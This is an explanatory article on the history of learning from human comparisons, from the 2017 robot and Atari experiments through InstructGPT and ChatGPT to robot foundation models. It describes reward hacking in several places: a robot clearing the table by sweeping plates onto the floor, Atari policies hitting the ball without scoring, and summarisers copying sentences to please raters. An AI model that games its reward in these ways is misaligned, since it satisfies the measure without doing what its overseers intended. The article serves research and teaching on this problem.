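# How preference learning moved from simulated robots to language models and back

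## What learning from comparisons is, and where it has been used

Preference learning is a way of training an AI system from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a formula that scores behaviour, then train the system to score highly. When people do the judging and the training method is reinforcement learning, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but researchers had already scaled it up in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. Robotics groups now apply it to large models that control physical machines.

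### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A robot arm with a camera stands at a table of dirty dishes. Many times a second, its software receives an observation (the camera image and the joint angles) and sends out an action (a small movement of each joint). The policy is the trained system, nowadays a neural network, that chooses the action. A trajectory, also called a "run" for a robot, is the full record of what the policy observed and did in one attempt. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

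A reward is a number attached to each step, higher when the step was better. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the total reward over a trajectory goes up on average. Most versions count late rewards for less than early ones. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

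Nothing here requires a robot. In an Atari game the actions are joystick moves, and in a language model they are words.

### Why nobody can write down the reward for "clean the table"

An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but some tasks have no obvious reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Rewards for such tasks are hard to write because they have to be functions of the robot's sensors. Suppose an engineer gives a point for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the table. The robot can collect every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor or parking its gripper in front of the lens. The engineer can add penalties for falling plates and a blocked camera, but there is no end to the ways the robot could go wrong. Researchers call it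 reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer meant.

Even a perfect test of success would give an untrained robot arm little to learn from. An arm moving at random will almost never clean a table, so a reward that arrives only at the end is zero on almost every attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that such a reward cannot distinguish a robot that is making progress from one that is standing still or undoing its own work. The traditional remedy is shaping, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. But Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that shaping tends to make reward hacking easier, because the intermediate rewards go to behaviour that usually accompanies success but is worthless by itself.

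For a single narrow task, a patient engineer can often write a good reward formula. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give the example of putting a bowl on a plate. The reward combines the distance to the target with a success condition that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. But each new task needs a new formula, and a general-purpose robot has many tasks.

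### Why ask people to compare

If people can recognize a clean table, a robot could learn from them how to clean one. They could demonstrate the task, score the robot's attempts or compare one attempt with another.

Robot learning relies heavily on demonstrations, but they have limits. A person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a policy trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging a behaviour takes less skill than performing it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies the same point to text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

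Scoring every action by hand takes too much human time, because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers instead train a network, called a reward model, on a modest number of human judgements, and it scores the rest of the behaviour automatically. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

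People can give these judgements as marks or as choices. Marks are hard to keep consistent, because one rater's 7 may be another's 5, and the same rater may grow harsher over an afternoon. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned them either to type a number for each item or to pick the larger of two. To compare the two groups, they converted the typed numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

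Direct comparison had lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. In principle this should not happen, since anyone who can give two accurate numbers can also say which is bigger. The paper's explanation is that people do not compare items by scoring each one and then subtracting.

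Comparisons had a much smaller advantage on questions of taste. The error rates were 29% and 31% for the quality of advertising taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of search results. These two tasks have no correct answer, so "error" here means disagreement between raters. Judging a chatbot's answer is surely closer to judging a tagline than to estimating the distance between two cities, so the experiments support using comparisons for language less strongly than the headline result suggests.

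Comparisons also carry little information. A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values, whereas a choice between two items yields at most one bit. In the statistical model that Shah and colleagues analysed, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to the number of judgements, so comparisons win only when they are sufficiently less noisy. Kaufmann and colleagues note a further danger: with so little information per label, a reward model can credit the wrong feature of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues themselves claimed only that comparisons were easier for people "in some domains" and equally useful for learning. I̶t̶ 

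### From choices to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs numbers, and raters supply only choices. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give behaviour A the score a and behaviour B the score b. For clips of a robot, each score is the sum of the rewards at every step in the clip. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

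Suppose the rewards in clip A sum to 2.0 and those in clip B to 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, so the formula gives a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% chance that the rater picks A. If the two sums were equal, the chance would be 50%. If A's sum were higher by two, it would be 88%, and if higher by three, 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

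The chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, which makes them 12.0 and 11.0, leaves the chance at 73%, because every term in the fraction is multiplied by exp(10), which cancels. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not that either is good. However, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels only when both clips have the same number of steps. Adding 0.1 per step, for example, gives a 60-step clip 6 more points but a 40-step clip only 4.

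To fit the reward model, engineers start with a network that gives arbitrary scores. For each human choice, they penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training reduces the average penalty, which raises the winners' scores and lowers the losers'.

The formula makes a fairly strong assumption about raters. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of a single underlying score, with mistakes becoming vanishingly rare as the gap between the two options' scores widens. But real raters sometimes click the wrong button, get tired, and disagree about what is good.

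### Older roots

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea that a number can stand for how good something is to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued for a calculus of pleasures and pains, Frank Ramsey gave the first quantitative treatment in 1931, and in 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's preferences behave like the expected value of a numerical utility. The word "reward" came from Edward Thorndike's and B. F. Skinner's psychological work on how consequences shape animal behaviour, and the mathematics of maximising it over time came from Richard Bellman's work on control in the 1950s. Lambert and colleagues think these strands fit together less well than they appear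 to, because control theory deals with stable goals, such as using the least energy, whereas people's preferences drift, sometimes within one labelling session. Lambert repeats this criticism in his later book, where he says that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number.

### Three settings

Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced learning behaviour from comparisons in 2011, on far simpler problems than those it later became famous for. It has since been used in three successive settings.

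- 2017, simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained policies with between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts, updating the reward model and the policy side by side.
- 2019 to 2022, language models. Lambert dates the first work on language models to 2019. Summarising and instruction-following came next, and then ChatGPT, whose developers credited RLHF in their announcement. Training now began from a capable model, which made it worth adding a KL penalty to stop the policy drifting too far from its starting point; a later method, DPO, dropped the separate reward model.
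- From about 2024, robot foundation models. Earlier preference methods for robots typically trained a separate reward model for each task, according to *Yuheng* (2026). Newer systems such as Robometer train one model for many tasks, partly on comparisons between whole trajectories, from a collection of a million.

A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The kind that controls robots is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA model as a system that takes camera images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates a robot's control commands. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also requires the system to build on at least one large vision or language foundation model.

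*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes Google's RT-2 as the turning point. In July 2023, Google announced that it had trained a language model that also handles images to produce robot actions. A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on 10 November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Because the instruction is now an input, the same policy can be told to "clean the table" and later to "scramble an egg". A reward model for such a policy has to take the instruction into account too.

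Comparisons are only one source of reward in this third setting. Liang and colleagues count 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with foundation models. Some rank executions against each other, while others estimate whether the task is done, how far along it is, or how much the policy can still achieve.

### Four assumptions

Four design choices in the 2017 experiments suited simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert and colleagues warn that assumptions inherited from earlier technology can become blind spots when the method moves to a new domain, and each of these four choices could become one.

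- What raters compare. In 2017 it was a pair of clips, each one to two seconds long. That is enough to see whether a simulated robot is running or falling over, but a second of table-cleaning may show only an arm moving through the air.
- What the reward depends on. Christiano and colleagues made it a function of the current observation and action in the robot tasks, and of the last four observations in Atari. They noted that in general it might have to depend on everything that came before. Whether a wiped table counts as clean can depend on whether the cloth was dirty.
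- Who judges. The raters were contractors without special expertise, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and answered a typical query in three to five seconds. This works if the better behaviour is visible to a layperson at a glance.
- When the feedback arrives. Raters judged the current policy's behaviour while training went on (online feedback), instead of labelling a fixed dataset beforehand (offline). Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

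## The 2017 method for simulated robots and Atari games

### Preference learning before 2017

Some of the earliest work on learning from comparisons was meant for robot swarms. The robots in a swarm are small, cheap and slightly different from one another, so simulators predict their behaviour poorly. The person in charge knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate its behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) needed only rankings from an expert. The robot performs a whole run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the software fits a score to the rankings. It then uses the score to search for the next policy to show the expert.

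They tested this on a simulated robot that had eight infrared sensors and had to cross a maze. The "expert" was a rule that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner. Comparisons generated by a rule or a known score instead of a rater are called synthetic. The robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 policies on average, whereas a search guided directly by the expert's rankings, with no learned score, needed 140.

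A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions by choosing each new run according to how useful its ranking was likely to be. The expert now only had to say whether the new run beat the best one so far. They tested the method on two small problems: "mountain car", in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a simplified model of chemotherapy dosing over twelve months. On both, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. The comparisons were again synthetic.

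Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compared single actions. Their program simulated the results of two actions taken in the same state and ranked the action with the better outcome higher. They used the same chemotherapy model. Earlier researchers had needed a numerical reward for it and had set a patient's death at −60, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought any such number arbitrary. They counted one treatment as better than another if the patient survived only under that treatment, or if it was at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size. Otherwise they left the two treatments unranked. This avoids trading tumour size against toxicity, but a reward model that gives every behaviour a single score cannot leave two treatments unranked.

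The 2017 experiments took the form of their questions from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also published in 2012. Wilson and colleagues asked which of two short runs, both starting in the same state, was closer to the desired behaviour. Their four benchmarks included balancing a pole on a cart and riding a simulated bicycle, where one run lasted a few seconds. A program that already knew a near-optimal policy answered the questions. The learned policies were simple functions of features that the researchers had picked by hand.

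Akrour and colleagues used software to cluster the robot's sensor and motor readings into recurring situations, and described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each one. They scored a run with a weighted sum of those shares, which is a very limited kind of reward model. Christiano and colleagues describe this work, too, as relying on hand-coded features, but that is not quite right, because the clustering produced the features.

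Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested preference learning with a human expert on a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. In 2014, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues described a procedure in *Programming by Feedback* that was already close to the 2017 method. The computer presents two solutions, the expert picks one, and the computer updates its estimate of what the expert values and searches for the next solution. Nobody had yet shown that this could work with deep neural networks, on tasks that take thousands of hours of practice, with a practical amount of human feedback.

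### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues kept the basic loop but used neural networks for the policy and the reward model. They split the loop into three processes that run in parallel.

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward, as predicted by the current reward model.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater as short clips. The rater picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
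3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training while the rater decides, and it switches to the improved reward model whenever one is ready. A few hours of human attention can therefore guide a training run that would take far too long to watch. Using short clips also helped. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

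A drawback is that the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, so a movement that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that earned more reward. The researchers used trust region policy optimization for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic for the Atari games. Both ran with settings that had worked for ordinary rewards, except that on the robot tasks the researchers adjusted a bonus for varied actions so that the policy would keep exploring as the reward changed.

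The policy and the reward model both started untrained. The first robot clips therefore showed random movement, and people had to judge which clip was less bad. A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks came from the untrained policy, as did the first 500 in each Atari game. In Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on these early comparisons before the policy began to learn, since an untrained reward model might have led the policy into bad behavior that later training could not correct.

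The reward models were tiny by later standards. Those for the robots had two layers of 64 units each, and those for Atari had four layers of image filters applied to game frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

### Fitting the reward model to fallible raters

The rule for fitting the reward model is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, extended to cover ties. Its usual name is the cross-entropy loss:

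loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. P is the probability from the Bradley–Terry model, and μ₁ and μ₂ represent the rater's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if the second, and ½ and ½ for a tie. The software discards pairs marked "can't tell".

For the two clips whose predicted rewards sum to 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.81 if the person calls a tie, halfway between 0.31 if they prefer the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives both clips the same sum, so training on ties moves the sums closer together. This matters in games where points are rare, because often neither clip will show anything of interest.

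The plain Bradley–Terry model copes badly with slips of the finger. Suppose the reward model correctly puts one clip ten points above another, and the rater hits the wrong key. The loss on that one comparison is 10, about as much as on 32 ordinary comparisons with a loss of 0.31. Training would then bend many sound scores to make a single mistake look less surprising. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In the running example, the chance that the rater prefers the first clip becomes

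0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 71%

The correction has little effect here, but it matters a great deal when the gap between two clips is large. The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95% whatever the gap, so the loss from the mistake is 3.0 instead of 10.

The other danger was overfitting, because a network trained on a few hundred comparisons can memorise them. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data to check for this, and penalised large network weights just enough to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. They also trained an ensemble, usually of three reward models. Each model was trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The software put the models' outputs on a common scale before averaging them, because comparisons alone do not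 determine where zero lies. The researchers also used disagreement among the models to help choose which clips to show the rater.

### Removing hints from the environment

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. But the standard versions of these tasks also revealed the goal in other ways.

In several of the robot tasks, an attempt ends as soon as the robot falls over. If the learned rewards are positive on average, a longer attempt collects more reward, so the policy learns to stay upright even though no rater asked for it. The researchers removed these early endings and instead added a penalty to the hidden reward, which could influence the policy only through comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the policy and covered the on-screen score with a black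 box. In the racing game Enduro, they also blacked out the speedometer.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the standard robot rewards that defined success. These rewards subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but a rater watching a video cannot see torque, so they dropped the penalty. That was reasonable for a test of whether people can convey a goal through video. It also made the test easier than one on a physical robot would be, because the robot's owner would care about strain on its joints and would have to convey that in some other way.

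### Results where the true reward was known

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ranging from keeping a pendulum upright to making a four-legged "ant" run. Raters made 700 comparisons for each task. The researchers compared the resulting policies with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and with policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

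With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, even though those comparisons were all derived from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes shortly before a high reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful.

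On the ant task, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the ant was standing upright, and this preference helped the ant learn to run. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that hand-written bonus helped less.

Atari was harder. Seven games each received 5,500 human comparisons, and the results varied a good deal.

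- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic comparisons led to nearly the same level in the end, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the policy improved substantially but never caught up.

Human comparisons usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human comparisons may have done worse because raters made mistakes, disagreed with other raters on the same run, or worked in bursts, which concentrated the labels on whatever the policy was doing at the time. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to understand.

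In Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward. A policy that acts at random almost never overtakes another car, so the reinforcement learning algorithm rarely found anything to learn from with either the true reward or synthetic comparisons. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the algorithm more to learn from.

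The explanations for these two human successes are plausible, but one run each is thin evidence that human comparisons beat the alternatives. Every curve for human feedback shows a single training run, whereas the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three in Atari, and results in deep reinforcement learning can differ widely between runs with identical settings. For two of the eight robot results with human feedback, an author of the paper also served as the rater because time was short. The broader finding, that comparisons can replace the reward function on many of these tasks, is much safer because repeated runs with synthetic feedback also support it.

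The true rewards in the robot tasks were simple formulas of positions, speeds and distances, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method could have learned them. They used neural networks so that the same method would work for goals with no such formula.

The researchers also tested whether choices are a worse training signal than numbers. They trained a reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip. An exact total contains more information than a choice between two clips, yet on the robot tasks the models trained on choices did much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The totals contained no human error, so the robot results suggest that comparisons can be easier for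 the network as well as for people.

### The backflip, and what it cost

All of these tasks already had a reward function, so nobody needed comparisons to solve them. Christiano and colleagues ran a more interesting test on a behaviour that had no reward function. They taught the "hopper", a simulated robot with one leg, to do repeated backflips, landing upright after each one. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

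They taught two other behaviours the same way. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons produced a policy that drove level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background scenery confused it. The evidence for all three behaviours is a set of videos, because there was no true reward to measure against. The raters were the researchers, who knew what they wanted and how the algorithm worked, so the backflip does not show that a layperson could have taught it as quickly.

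The cost was low for one Atari game. The researchers estimated that a day of computing on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would gain little, since labels already cost about as much as computing. The estimate leaves out the researchers' own time and the failed attempts, and the minimum wage is enough only for raters who need no expertise. Still, it supported the paper's central claim that human feedback had become cheap enough to use with the reinforcement learning of the day.

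### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

When training starts from a random policy, the policy may never do anything interesting. Every pair of clips then shows two kinds of failure, and the rater can teach it little. Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, traps and keys, is a well-known example because random play hardly ever earns a point. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by first showing the policy how to play. The team was again from DeepMind and OpenAI, and three of its members had worked on the 2017 paper.

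An experienced game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings. It then played by itself, and raters compared clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long as before. After the reward model had trained on these comparisons, the policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards attached. The main loop of practice and comparison then began. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, including 500 at the start.

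Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the policy gradient method with deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They used a single reward model instead of the ensemble. In some experiments, they added labels automatically by pairing clips of the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration clip as better.

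They tested nine games, six from the 2017 experiments and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) chosen because they are hard to explore. Most runs used synthetic comparisons. The table gives average scores for the version that used demonstrations, the full schedule of synthetic comparisons and the automatic labels. It also lists the demonstrator's own average and the score of a similar algorithm that had the demonstrations and the true reward.

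| Game | Demonstrator | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

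The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about a thousand comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues count its performance in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, and it also beat the demonstrator's average in Breakout. In the other six games it stayed well below the demonstrator. Training on the true reward usually led to higher scores, as expected, because that algorithm received the reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the policy's experience.

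Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator was not very good and the policy could do better without copying the demonstrations.

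The clean-up of the environment backfired in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. The policy never learned to surface. Because the researchers had hidden the ends of games, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the policy could more than make up for it by shooting fish in the time it saved. The comparisons also gave the reward model little information about how much more a rescued group of divers was worth than a fish. If one clip is worth 10 points, a synthetic rater gives the same answer whether the other is worth 11 or 100. The reward model can work out the size of the difference only if it happens to see other pairs with clips of intermediate value.

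Human raters fared less well than in 2017. Their comparisons beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the problem was ordinary error. Raters chose the wrong clip 5% to 10% of the time, while the assumption of 10% random answers allows for only 5%, because half of random answers are right by chance. The rest came from raters trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. The same habit of rewarding apparent progress had made Enduro a success a year earlier. It seems to help when the progress leads to the goal, which raters cannot always judge.

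The new results also help explain that earlier success. Deep Q-learning with synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 setup with synthetic comparisons had scored zero. The comparisons had therefore contained enough information, but the older algorithm had failed to explore. Human raters had made up for this weakness in the reinforcement learning, which is a narrower achievement than describing the goal better.

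The demonstrations stayed in the training data after the initial imitation phase, and an extra loss term kept pulling the policy towards the demonstrator's actions. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that pull, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Chatbot developers later settled on much the same order, with imitation first and comparisons second, and also had to decide how far to let the policy drift from its starting point.

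## What changed when the method was applied to language models

### The road to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, soon turned from robots and games to text. With five colleagues at OpenAI, they asked people to choose between passages written by GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave practical and safety reasons for the move. The practical reason was that the automatic scores available for tasks such as summarising were poor measures of quality, and training a model to maximise them could make its writing worse. The safety reason was that people express complicated values in language, and some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on it. In "debate", for example, AI systems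 argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), added that Atari games and simulated robots "do not capture the complexity of language".

The first two tasks were about style. Raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. Offering four options saves time, because the rater reads the excerpt only once. Extended to four options, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of picking an option as the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. After 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

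The other two tasks, summarising news articles and posts from the forum Reddit, took 60,000 choices each and went less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked those of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences even more. Ziegler and colleagues thought the human summaries were better. They suspected that raters who wanted to work quickly were checking whether a summary was copied, since a copied sentence is almost always accurate. The policy had learned to do what the raters rewarded, much as the Atari policies had learned to hit the ball instead of scoring.

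The next paper kept only the Reddit task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained their raters much more closely, and used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They objected to ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates human-written summaries, because it penalises an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym. They also worried that, in the longer term, more powerful systems would make mistakes that were subtler and more dangerous than a bad summary.

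Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the largest such model's figure by about five points, to about 65%. These models also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which they had not trained.

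Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from a single task to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models, including requests for stories, brainstorming, answers to questions and rewriting. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, so the dataset held between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The comparisons overlapped heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training prevented the overfitting.

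The resulting models, called InstructGPT, ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smallest to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. They preferred the largest to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

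ChatGPT followed that November. OpenAI (2022) described the training as the InstructGPT method with small differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI repeated the process several times. OpenAI traced some of ChatGPT's faults to this training. The model was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and it sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence, which was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth".

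### Starting from a policy that can already write

Unlike the untrained policies of 2017, a language model has already been trained on a large part of the web before anyone compares its answers. Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues then added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Ibarz and colleagues had already found that imitation before preference learning helped in Atari games.

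The reward model also starts from a language model. Engineers replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore starts with a good representation of what the text means, and the comparisons only have to teach it which meanings people prefer. This probably explains why 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a style. A single Atari game had taken about as many, but its network was far smaller and had to learn from scratch what the pixels showed.

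Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network as both policy and reward model, without success. They had at most 60,000 human choices but two million practice answers, and could not train one network on both without overfitting the choices.

### One score for a whole answer

Christiano and colleagues gave each step of a clip its own reward and added up the rewards. In the language papers, the reward model reads a prompt x and a complete answer y and returns one score, r(x, y). A 48-token summary receives no reward for the first 47 tokens and the whole score at the last. Stiennon and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, so a late token counts as much as an early one. Researchers have since tried scoring individual steps or stretches of an answer, but one score per answer became the standard.

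Moving to text also removed most of the environment. In an Atari game, each joystick move changes the screen in a way that the policy has to discover. In text, writing a token only makes the answer one token longer. When the answer ends, it is scored, and the next prompt comes from a list that the policy cannot influence. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. Lambert notes that RLHF on language models is therefore very different from traditional reinforcement learning, even though it borrows the algorithms.

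The clips compared in 2017 generally began in different situations, so a rater might prefer one because the robot happened to start upright. With language models, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, just as both runs in Wilson and colleagues' questions started in the same state, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

### PPO replaces the 2017 optimisers

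All three language papers replaced the earlier optimisers with proximal policy optimization (PPO). John Schulman, lead author on the trust region policy optimization paper, had published PPO with colleagues in 2017 as a simpler successor to that method.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 512 at a time for summaries.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token what score the answer was heading for.
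4. Tokens after which the outcome was better than expected become more likely, and those after which it was worse become less likely.

PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the answer, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. With the usual limit of 20%, there is no benefit to raising a token's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12 until the next round. This keeps a few answers that scored well by chance from ruining the policy in one update.

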